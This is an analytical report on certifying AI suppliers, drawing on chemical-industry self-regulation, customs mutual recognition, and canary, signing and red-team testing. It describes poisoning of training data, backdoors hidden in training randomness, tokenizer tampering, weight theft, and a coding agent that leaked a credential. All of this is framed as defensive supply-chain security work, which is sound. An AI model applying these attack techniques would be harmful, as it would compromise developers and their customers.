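The American chemical industry has had a shared label since 1989, when its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Five years earlier, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls also found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

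Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own targets for pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year, and the programme didn't require anyone else to verify it. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short. One board member said it encouraged members to comply but didn't force them to.

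King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for its size and type of product. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join the self-regulation program, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join.

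Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between firms. King and Lenox suggest that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully.

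In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firms that joined. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

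For accidents, by contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. Another method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that the programme helped.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Members may have followed the programme only where it served their own interests. If AI suppliers behave the same way, a certificate would do more to protect a vendor's secrets than to keep poisoned examples out of the data it sells, because the customer suffers most of the harm from poisoning.

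The association eventually brought in outside auditors, for reasons described in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). In 1992, campaigners called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only about one in ten facilities answered them all. The association added peer review in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the calls in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

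Third-party certification had surprisingly little effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. An earlier draft apparently found a reduction, so the result may depend on the method. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities. They suggested in their working paper that safety might already have improved as much as the programme could make it.

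The auditors certified the members' management practices, and a company can manage its pollution in an orderly way without reducing it. AI certificates based on SOC 2 or ISO 42001 could have the same weakness. Such audits can still work, since injuries fell at the workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001.

King and Lenox argue that self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could turn to the government's nuclear regulator. The institute had twice given the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. No regulator inspects AI suppliers in this way, so a certifier would have to rely mainly on customers to punish a supplier that lost its certificate.

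### What certification would cost small suppliers

Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on how much the supplier sells. If a certificate cost $50,000 a year, including staff time, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a vendor with sales of $500,000 but 0.05 percent for one with sales of $100 million. Customs schemes seem to have favoured large firms in the same way. AML RightSource notes that CTPAT's members account for a large share of US imports but are a small fraction of the firms that move goods across borders.

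Once most buyers expect a certificate, small vendors may have to pay for it or leave the market. Government purchasing can also put small vendors at a disadvantage. GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates discounted software for federal agencies, signed its first direct contract with a small business only in October 2026, about a year and a half after the programme began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Large suppliers could also help write the criteria and make their own expensive practices the standard.

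If certification left developers with two dataset vendors instead of ten, a breach at one could affect half the industry. Large vendors may well be more secure than small ones, so breaches might be rarer, but each would do more damage.

A certificate can also help small firms. Customers already know the big cloud hosts, but a new vendor with excellent security has no easy way to prove it and fewer people to answer customers' questionnaires. Certification would help such a vendor if it cost less than the separate reviews it replaced and if customers stopped asking for those reviews.

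Open dataset projects are harder to fit into a certification scheme. Many have no revenue, no premises and nobody with the authority to make every contributor follow a security policy. Lieggi and colleagues recount that when the EU first proposed its Cyber Resilience Act, open-source foundations warned that making developers responsible for their code's security would have a "chilling effect". A rule that AI developers could train only on certified data might similarly push open datasets out of use, including carefully made ones. It might be better for a company or foundation to check and vouch for a particular release of a dataset, so that the volunteers wouldn't have to apply for certification.

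Certifiers could ask less of small suppliers. Under a Texas law in force since September 2025, businesses with fewer than 250 employees can avoid punitive damages after a data breach if they followed a security programme suited to their size. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits when tailoring its AI security requirements, according to AGORA.

However, a vendor with five employees can deliver 250 poisoned documents as easily as one with 5,000 employees, and an attacker would choose whichever had weaker checks. It would be safer to hold small vendors to the same standard and help them pay for it. Lieggi and colleagues want the large companies that rely on open-source software to share the cost of securing it, through foundations or consortia. AI developers could do the same for the small vendors and open datasets they use.

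## Can one country rely on another's certificates?

A customs authority gives up little when it recognises another country's certificates, because it lowers the risk score of the certified firm's shipments but can still open the containers. Even so, some EU member states have barely recognised certificates from the rest of the EU, although the law requires them to. Countries could recognise each other's certificates for dataset vendors on similar terms, since the buyer can test the data again on arrival. A certificate for a weight custodian is much harder to accept, because the government that issued it may want the weights.

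### How two customs authorities reach an arrangement

In a 2008 letter that GAO published, CBP's parent department set three conditions for recognising a foreign scheme. The scheme had to be about security, already be operating, and include at least some checking that companies did what they claimed. According to Krupinsky's CBP presentation, *Understanding how MRA works and realizing the benefits*, the two authorities then agree on a work plan, compare their criteria, watch each other validate companies, assess the results and, finally, negotiate a text.

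It matters that authorities watch each other's validations, because they can apply the same criteria very differently. Before the United States and the EU recognised each other's schemes, their officials made 27 joint visits in the EU and four in the United States, according to EU Monitor. The EU had almost 9,000 authorised traders by the end of 2011. The visits could show how inspectors worked, but they were far too few to show how well either side had checked its typical member.

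The US-EU Joint Customs Cooperation Committee (2012) adopted the resulting decision in May 2012. It covers only CTPAT's Tiers 2 and 3, so American firms that CBP has certified on paper but never visited don't qualify. It covers European traders only if their authorisation includes security. The decision applies to the two schemes as they stood in 2012, and the authorities may have to make more joint visits if either scheme changes.

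Each authority then needs to know who the other's members are, so the two exchange names, addresses, identification numbers, validation dates and current status. In the EU, a firm must first consent to this. Setting up the exchange can take years. The EU and Canada signed their decision in October 2022, but it came into force only on August 1, 2025, according to the Canada Treaty Series (2025). The European Outdoor Group's *EU–Türkiye mutual recognition of Authorised Economic Operators* reports that a similar agreement with Türkiye will also have to wait for a working data exchange.

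The main benefit is that each authority counts the other's certificate in a firm's favour when deciding what to inspect. It may also process the firm's goods sooner, including after a border closure, and treat the firm as a safe business partner when assessing its own applicants. The European Commission says that to get the benefit, an EU exporter has to give its number to the importer abroad, who enters it on the customs declaration. If the importer leaves it out, the foreign authority may never learn that the exporter is certified.

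Recognition doesn't make the firm a member of the foreign scheme, exempt it from inspection, or cover the EU's simplified customs procedures. Either authority can stop giving benefits to a particular firm, and can leave the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

Under *Decision No 1/2022 of the European Union-Canada Joint Customs Cooperation Committee* (2025), each side tells the other when it has suspended one of its own members, but the routine exchange leaves out the reason. The other side can request more information under a separate customs agreement. This gap would matter for AI because a developer that had trained on a suspended vendor's data would urgently need to know whether the vendor had missed a deadline or delivered poisoned records.

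### What auditors found inside the EU

Recognition should be easiest inside the EU, where 27 countries share one customs law and each must accept the others' authorisations. The European Court of Auditors' *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023), the Croatian edition of its audit of the authorised economic operator (AEO) scheme, covers 2019 to 2022. The auditors visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain.

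Only the Netherlands automatically recognised traders certified elsewhere, by copying their details from the EU's shared database into its own customs system. In the other countries, a trader had to point out its status, and doing so didn't guarantee any benefit. Spain recognised the status only if the trader was registered as a Spanish taxpayer. Denmark first had to issue the trader a technical number. Bulgaria didn't recognise other countries' authorisations.

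The five countries also disagreed about whom to certify. EU law bars traders that have committed serious or repeated infringements of customs or tax rules, but doesn't define either term. Bulgaria counted a customs infringement as serious if the fine exceeded 25,000 leva, about €12,800. The Netherlands counted one as serious only if it was a crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decided case by case. A trader with a large fine but no criminal offence might fail in Bulgaria and pass in the Netherlands, and the Dutch decision would then bind both countries.

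An authority can ask its counterparts in other member states what they know about an applicant. If they don't reply within 80 days, the law treats the applicant as having met the criteria in question. Authorities in 15 countries left 94 of 1,071 such requests (about 9 percent) unanswered. Some of them may have checked and found nothing to report, but the asking authority could not distinguish them from those that hadn't checked.

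Authorities also shared information poorly after certification. When a certified firm had branches in other countries, the authority that had certified it did not learn of the branches' infringements, so it had no reason to look at the firm again. After the criteria changed, member states had to reassess all 14,707 existing authorisations by May 2019, but one of the five countries fully reassessed only 40 percent of its traders and partially reassessed the rest. The Commission could not give the auditors accurate figures for suspensions and revocations because member states recorded them inconsistently.

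The auditors examined five applications in each country and found no major problems in how the authorities had handled them. They concluded that the scheme does make trade easier and supply chains more secure. The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023) reported that the findings on Ireland were broadly positive.

Recognition can fail in two ways. When Bulgaria ignores a Dutch certificate, the trader loses a benefit but Bulgaria's security doesn't suffer. Accepting a certificate that rests on a weak check or an unanswered letter increases the danger, but the trader still benefits. Traders have reason to complain only about the first problem, so their complaints are a poor guide to whether recognition is safe.

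The European Commission's reply, *The Authorised Economic Operators*, accepted all the recommendations, most of them with reservations. The Commission intended to use a planned customs reform to make authorities answer each other's requests, but would not commit to the content of future law. It also agreed to monitor whether member states gave traders their benefits, but said it could not ensure that they did because this was within the states' own powers. An international scheme for AI suppliers would probably have a weaker central body than the Commission, which at least oversees a law shared by its member states.

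### When inspectors can't enter the country

Some governments won't allow foreign inspectors in. Because China kept CBP's staff out, American importers that bought only from China could not reach CTPAT's higher tiers. In 2006 Congress told CBP to test whether private firms could do the validations instead, and CBP chose China for the trial.

CBP approved 11 private firms as validators and opened the trial in May 2007 to importers that got at least 75 percent of their goods from China. The validators had to be independent of the companies they visited, carry liability insurance and sign confidentiality agreements. The importer had to pay for the validation, and the validators would send their findings to CBP, which would make the final decision.

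By December 2007, 14 of 304 eligible importers had expressed interest, and only one had gone through a validation. According to GAO, importers worried mainly about the cost and about giving business secrets to a third party. The trial had run for only seven months, so a few more might have joined later, but the response was still very weak given that the scheme was importers' only route to the higher tiers.

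CBP also didn't give the private validators the questionnaire that its specialists used, so each of the 11 firms developed its own. Even if many importers had taken part, CBP would have struggled to compare the results.

AI suppliers would probably be more worried about secrecy than the importers were. An importer's validator sees factories and shipping routes, whereas a validator at a dataset vendor might see what a leading developer is training its next model to do.

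### Choosing the laxest authority

If every country accepts every other country's certificates, a bad supplier needs to fool only one authority. Suppose three authorities wrongly certify 2 percent, 2 percent and 20 percent of the bad suppliers that apply to them. If suppliers can choose where to apply, all the bad ones will go to the third authority, and 20 percent of them will get a certificate. If a central office assigns suppliers at random, the share falls to 8 percent, the average of the three rates.

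A rejected supplier may also apply to other authorities. If it tries each one and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting at least one certificate is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80), or about 23 percent. The table assumes that 100 of 1,000 applicants are bad and that every good applicant passes.

| Rule | Bad suppliers certified | Share of all certified suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two strict authorities count | 2 | 0.2% |
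| Random assignment | 8 | 0.9% |
| Free choice, one application | 20 | 2.2% |
| Free choice, may try all three | 23 | 2.5% |

These shares look small because most applicants in the example are good. But a developer that knew which authority had issued a certificate could choose suppliers that were much less likely than average to be bad. If the 900 good suppliers split evenly among the three authorities and the bad ones all applied to the lax one, about 6 percent of the suppliers certified by the lax authority would be bad, and none of those certified by the other two would be. A certificate should therefore name its issuer, because developers can't make this distinction if a recognition arrangement puts a common logo in place of the issuer's name.

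The EU partly avoids the problem. According to the European Commission, a trader cannot choose the country where it applies, and by default must apply where it keeps its main customs accounts. Moving a trading business to find an easier authority is expensive. A dataset vendor could move far more easily, since it may need little more than a registered office and an internet connection. Assigning applicants to authorities at random would be safer, but governments may not want foreign officials to certify domestic companies. Random assignment was part of the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

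Authorities could at least share their rejections, which would stop a supplier from quietly applying to one after another. They would also need a way to find out which of them was lax. Joint visits help, but a handful would not reliably distinguish an authority that passes 2 percent of bad suppliers from one that passes 20 percent.

### Security certificates for digital products

Governments have for over two decades recognised each other's security certificates for digital products, such as firewalls and smart cards, under an international evaluation standard called the Common Criteria. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About 30 countries belong to the recognition arrangement, and some accept certificates without issuing any.

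The standard has seven levels of evaluation. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but a 2014 revision generally limited recognition to level 2, or to evaluations that follow a detailed profile members have agreed for that type of product. At level 2, evaluators study the product's design and test it against fairly simple attacks. The standard doesn't require them to see the source code below level 4.

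So the governments recognise each other's shallower evaluations but mostly not the deeper ones. This seems sensible, because a deep evaluation depends more on the evaluator's skill, which a foreign government has trouble judging from a certificate. Detailed profiles help by specifying exactly which tests laboratories should run. A smaller group of European countries has long recognised deeper evaluations of products such as smart cards, with which their laboratories have a lot of shared experience. Under the wider arrangement, a government may also refuse a foreign certificate when the product will protect classified information.

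Labels for consumer devices are a simpler case. Singapore gives internet-connected products, such as cameras and door locks, a security label with four levels. For the lower two levels, the manufacturer declares that it meets the requirements. Level 3 adds a laboratory's analysis of the software, and level 4 adds attempts to break in. Singapore treats Germany's label, which also rests on the manufacturer's declaration, as equal to its level 2, and Finland's as equal to its level 3.

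Singapore's approach would suit AI suppliers because it converts each foreign label into a level on Singapore's own scale. A government that recognised AI certificates this way could accept a foreign review of a vendor's access controls without assuming that anyone had tested the vendor's data. It would need to update the conversions regularly, since a foreign scheme can change its checks and keep the same label.

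Both arrangements mostly cover products that a buyer can test again. A country that doubts a foreign certificate for a firewall can buy the firewall and examine it. It could do the same with a dataset or a fine-tuned model, within the limits of the available tests. But it can inspect a data centre in another country only with that government's permission.

### Trusted data centres and the American AI Exports Program

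The United States has come closest to certifying AI facilities abroad, but it has done so alone, without recognising anyone else's certificates. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that expanded the Validated End User programme for data centres. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could apply for a universal status, which let them build data centres in most countries without a separate licence for each one. Companies based in most other countries could apply for a status covering one country at a time.

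The security conditions were demanding and included the high baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for the cloud services it uses. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Yet even a company with universal status could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. The US government evidently thought that a site's location still posed a risk even if its security was good.

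The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The rule was therefore never tested in practice, and its reversal shows that a supplier could spend heavily to earn a government status that is then abolished.

The Trump administration's American AI Exports Program instead invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, models and applications. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), the package must also include cybersecurity measures, and the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* lists the rewards as help from American officials in winning business and priority in export licensing and access to federal financing.

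The International Trade Administration (2026) had received 78 applications by July 6, 2026, with decisions still to come. Approval is a much weaker assurance than a security certificate, because the programme requires companies to include cybersecurity measures but does not require an inspector to find them working. Its main purpose is to sell American technology. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should not use the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it does, companies will have little reason to accept stricter security in return for approval.

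A certificate for a building also doesn't settle who can use its machines remotely. On November 15, 2026, the US government issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round export restrictions by renting chips they could not import (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It also requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A foreign certifier of weight custodians would have a similar problem, since an administrator in one country can often control machines in another.

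No government appears to have agreed to accept another's security certificates for AI suppliers. National AI safety institutes, including the British and American ones, have shared methods and tested models together, but mostly to assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Under private arrangements, the bodies that approve ISO 27001 certifiers in different countries recognise each other's approvals, so a certificate from one country is usually acceptable in another. But suppliers can choose their certifier, so they may seek out the laxest one.

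### Would a state accept a foreign certificate for model weights?

Customs recognition works partly because neither government wants the other's exporters to smuggle weapons or drugs. The exporting country may be careless, but it rarely gains from a false certificate. This helps explain how the EU could agree in 2014 to recognise trusted traders certified by China. If a Chinese certificate is wrong, European officers can still find the problem at the border.

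A government that certifies a custodian of valuable model weights may have an intelligence service that wants a copy of them. If that government ordered the custodian to hand over the weights, its own certifier would be unable to object. Even an honest inspection would therefore not address the developer's most serious worry.

The inspection could also help a thief. To certify a custodian, inspectors need to know where the copies are, who can reach them and how the limits on outgoing data work. An inspector who passed this information to an intelligence service would save it months of work. A developer might reasonably prefer a host that no foreign government had inspected to one whose weaknesses a foreign government had on file. A government that uses a data centre for its own secrets would also not want foreign inspectors inside.

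A developer's own government could carry out the inspections, as the United States does with validated data centres abroad. This would remove the certifier's conflict of interest, but the host government would still control the territory and could enter the building after the inspectors leave. Confidential computing would help only partly, because the host government would have plenty of time to attack the chips physically.

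Under defence agreements among NATO members and other allies, one government vouches that a contractor on its territory is fit to hold another government's classified information. The second government accepts this because it has already decided to trust the first with the information. A similar arrangement for model weights could work among close allies, although they would have to accept some risk, since allies also spy on each other. It would not help establish trust between rivals.

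Some governments instead look at which countries' laws bind the host. France's SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive cloud services limits foreign ownership and requires protection from non-European laws that could force a provider to hand over data. American cloud companies can therefore fail to qualify on their own even if their security is excellent. The criterion can serve as protectionism, as critics have said, but for model weights it addresses a real danger that a technical inspection would miss.

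The most realistic arrangement would be for countries to recognize each other's certificates only for protection against criminals and other private attackers, roughly the lower three of RAND's five security levels. Most governments want to keep these attackers out, so their interests are close enough for one to rely on another's inspectors. For protection against states, a foreign certificate would have to explicitly exclude attacks by the host government, and a developer that saw that government as a threat should store its weights in another country.

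## What checks would make a supplier certificate informative?

A developer would learn much more from a supplier certificate if the certifier not only reviewed how the firm is run but also tested its products and defences without warning. In 2026, researchers discovered break-ins at three AI hosts by planting fake secrets in ordinary requests and waiting for somebody to use them. A certifier could run similar tests on dataset and fine-tuning vendors. Every test misses some problems, but cheap tests run constantly can deter cheating better than a thorough audit every few years.

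### The Pentagon's trusted chip suppliers

The US defence department has tried both certifying firms and testing products. In the early 2000s it worried that a foreign factory could hide a malicious circuit in a chip meant for a weapon. Under its Trusted Foundry programme, it accredited companies that could design, make and package chips securely, and it bought some of its most sensitive chips from them.

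Military orders are a tiny part of the chip market, so few advanced manufacturers had much reason to seek accreditation. For years the US Defense Department depended on IBM for its most advanced trusted chips. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. The buildings and most of the staff stayed the same, but the department had to decide again whether to trust them.

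By about 2020, defence officials were promoting a different approach, which they called "zero trust" or "quantifiable assurance". They would trust no factory by default and would ask for evidence about the chip and each step of its production. They argued that guarding a factory against outsiders did little to protect against insiders, and that relying on accredited firms kept the department from using the best commercial chips. Accreditation continued alongside the new approach.

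Testing chips is hard too. To compare a chip with its design, a laboratory may have to strip it layer by layer, which destroys it. But a factory makes many chips from one design, so the laboratory can destroy a few to learn about the rest. Models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can copy them without damaging them. However, a fine-tuned model has no design that shows what its weights should be.

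### Two million planted secrets

Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested AI inference providers without looking at their procedures. Moore (2026), its chief research officer, reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the team sent about two million prompts containing canaries, unique secrets that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. Some were passwords or links, and others were keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret went into one prompt to one provider. If anyone used a secret, the team could identify the prompt and provider it came from.

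According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the canaries exposed thefts at three providers, none of which knew about them until Dragos contacted them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. One attacker appears to have had access to two of the providers at once.

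The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. This is a serious breach, but it doesn't show that they could also reach the weights, which are stored deeper in a provider's systems.

Some stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention setting, under which a provider should not keep prompts after answering them. The setting can't stop an intruder from copying a prompt as it arrives. Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on one marketplace for AI inference offered the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

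In another case, somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

Dragos did not name the three breached providers either, so outsiders can't check whether those providers held security certificates. The study is evidence that canaries can find thefts that providers miss, but it can't show whether certified providers do better than others.

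### What OpenRouter and the providers did

OpenRouter passes its customers' AI requests to many providers. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter removed three providers after the study and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for individual models). Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, notes that some endpoints lost that status only as a precaution, so not all 125 had necessarily broken a promise.

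Zero-retention status worked like a small certificate, because customers could ask OpenRouter to use only endpoints that had it. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continually and will require assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's status. It also told all the customers who might have been affected. But as of December 1 it had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A developer who bought directly from one of them could not have learned of the removal from OpenRouter's announcement.

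Some providers published their own accounts. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had collected samples of requests to test its software and stored them in a private repository. Its AI coding agent then put a credential for the repository into public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials from security researchers.

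An auditor who checked only the systems that answer customers' requests would have missed this repository. Canaries are useful here because they stay in the data wherever the supplier copies it.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and had automatically opened some of those links. It switched this off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem and deleted the stored links. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed. Security software often opens links to check them, so MiniMax's explanation is plausible. A certifier should therefore treat an opened link as a reason to ask questions, and the use of a planted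 key as much stronger evidence of theft.

### What canaries miss

A canary key planted in a request reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. If an intruder copies one request in 1,000 and tries one in ten of the keys they find, each canary has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing them. A certifier would have about a 10 percent chance of detecting the theft with 1,000 canaries and a 95 percent chance with 30,000. At a tenth of a cent per request, the larger test would cost only $30.

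Sending more canaries won't catch a thief who wants the prompts themselves and ignores every key. The provider might also recognise the test prompts and handle them more carefully, so the certifier would have to buy access under ordinary names and write prompts that resemble real customers' work.

A canary may also point to a route rather than a company. One of the stolen keys had passed through a router that quietly forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace. Developers can't request certificates from suppliers they don't know they have, and when Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it could not identify.

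Canaries that detect stolen weights are harder to build. NVIDIA has described how to add one to models saved in Pickle, a common file format that can run code when somebody opens the file. The code can alert the owner, but a careful thief would open the file on a machine with no internet connection, and safer formats don't run code. A custodian could instead store a decoy file that no legitimate job uses and raise an alarm whenever anyone reads it.

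### What a signature proves

Signing lets a customer check whether a model or dataset has changed since its producer released it. The producer computes a fingerprint of each file, lists the fingerprints in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds. The customer computes the fingerprints again and checks the signature with the producer's public key. An attacker who changes a file can't sign a new manifest without the private key.

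A signed provenance record also states how the producer made the file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that a record for training data list each source with its exact version, origin, fingerprint and amount of text, as well as every change made before training. It also recommends that developers sign the copies of a model saved during training and verify them before the next stage.

These records can form a chain. The dataset vendor signs its data, the fine-tuning vendor records the fingerprints of the data and the original model, and the custodian checks the fingerprint of the finished model. If somebody later finds poisoned data in one source, customers can work out which models were trained on that source.

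A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly this file, not that the file is harmless. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, by Google's Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), recommends signing and provenance for AI but says it doesn't cover how well a model behaves.

Attackers can also steal the key or take over the system that does the signing. The blog post *PROVENANCE THEATRE* (2026) uses the May 2026 compromise of TanStack, a family of web-programming libraries, to argue that signed software isn't necessarily safe. According to the post, the usual attestation proves which automated system built a package and from which code repository. This gives little assurance if an attacker controls either one.

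The signature has to cover every file that affects the result. The security consultancy ControlPlane describes an attack on the tokenizer, a file that converts between text and the tokens a model works with. The model processes the prompt normally, but the altered tokenizer changes the answer when converting it back to text, so a custodian that checked only the weights would not detect the attack.

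Signing requires few resources, but many producers don't do it. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, offered signatures, but few people used them, probably because managing the keys was a nuisance. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, likewise says that supply-chain security must be practical to use to be effective. A certifier could make signing a condition of the certificate.

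A dishonest vendor can still put false statements in a provenance record. If somebody then finds the real source, the vendor's signature makes the lie easy to prove, and the certifier has clear grounds to expel the vendor.

### Planting bad records at a dataset vendor

A certifier can test how well a dataset vendor catches poisoned records by covertly submitting some. Such tests can expose serious failures. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the checkpoints had detailed procedures.

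The certifier's testers would take jobs as annotators at a dataset vendor and submit a few poisoned records among honest ones. To test data that the vendor collects from the web, the certifier could put test pages where the vendor's crawler will find them. The certifier would keep a fingerprint of every planted record so that, before training, the customer could delete any that got through. Five testers working a 40-hour week at $50 an hour would cost $10,000.

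If the vendor catches all of 60 planted records, the certifier can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 of that kind. But at a miss rate of one in 20, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned records in the dataset could submit 5,000 and expect 250 to get through. If the vendor only deletes the 4,750 it catches, the attack succeeds, whereas tracing them to the annotator and re-examining that person's other work would probably stop it. The certifier should therefore score how the vendor responds to the records it catches as well as how many it catches.

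The test measures only how well the vendor catches the kinds of poison the certifier thought of. It would reveal little about an attack whose records all look innocent, such as number sequences generated by a model with a hidden trait. A vendor might also watch new annotators closely and trust long-serving ones, so the certifier would need to leave some testers in place for months.

### Repeating a fine-tuning vendor's work

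A certifier can repeat a fine-tuning vendor's training to check that the vendor did what it reported. The vendor first sends fingerprints of the original model, the data, the training program and the copies of the model saved during training, so that it can't change its account later without someone noticing. The certifier then reruns all of the training or randomly chosen parts of it, starting each part from one saved copy and comparing the result with the next saved copy.

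The results rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The certifier has to allow for small differences, and a clever vendor might hide a change inside that allowance.

Repeating only part of a training run saves money but can miss tampering. Suppose the vendor's saved copies of the model divide the run into 100 stretches, and the certifier repeats five at random. If the vendor added poisoned examples to 30 stretches, the certifier has an 84 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the vendor put all the poisoned examples in one stretch, the chance falls to 5 percent.

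Fine-tuning usually costs much less than training a model from scratch, so it often makes sense for a certifier to repeat the whole run. If a vendor does 50 jobs a year and each uses $2,000 of computing power, repeating five of them would cost $10,000, plus staff time. The certifier would have to see the vendor's methods, which some vendors will want to keep secret. As a compromise, it could supervise the repeat run on the vendor's own machines.

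If the vendor's declared data contained poisoned examples, a repeat training run would reproduce the backdoor. Somebody still has to check the data and test the model, although current backdoor detectors are limited. The customer or certifier should also supply the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a vendor can hide a backdoor in them.

### Unannounced tests of a custodian

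A weight custodian could agree in its contract to tests at any time of year. A few managers would have to know about each test so that nobody called the police, but the security staff would not be told. The testers could try to log in as a former employee, get from a research machine to the systems that serve customers, or copy a large decoy file out of the building. They would record whether each attempt worked and how long the staff took to notice.

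The certifier can automate some tests and run them daily. It can search public code for the custodian's keys and try any it finds, which would have caught LiteLLM's exposed key. It can also send canaries through the inference service. But break-in tests need skilled people. Four testers for two working weeks at $1,500 a day each would cost $60,000, and a custodian with six sites would need several such tests.

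If testers fail to break in, that is only moderate evidence of good security, because they have two weeks and must obey the law. An intelligence service may have years, and it can bribe or threaten staff. The certificate should state which of RAND's levels of attacker the testers tried to imitate. Because a test might accidentally interrupt a live service, custodians will also want to limit what the testers may touch, and real attackers won't respect those limits.

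### How often to check

A supplier that is tempted to cheat can compare the gain, *G*, with the penalty it expects. If the certifier audits it with probability *a* in a year, an audit detects the cheating with probability *d*, and the penalty is *P*, then cheating doesn't pay if

*a × d × P > G*.

With a 2 percent audit rate and a 50 percent chance of detection, *a × d* is 0.01, so the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain. For a vendor that saved $200,000 a year by skipping its checks, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million, which would bankrupt many vendors. With one visit every four years, as in CTPAT, and the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed eight times the gain.

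With a private certifier, the penalty is mostly the business a supplier loses when it loses its certificate. Suppose certified work earns the same vendor $1 million in profit a year. The table shows the lowest audit rate that would deter the vendor.

| Penalty | Cost to the vendor | Audit rate needed if audits detect 10% of cheating | If they detect 50% | If they detect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
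| 90-day suspension | $250,000 | More than one a year | More than one a year | 89% a year |
| One-year suspension | $1 million | More than one a year | 40% a year | 22% a year |
| Three-year expulsion | $3 million | 67% a year | 13% a year | 7% a year |

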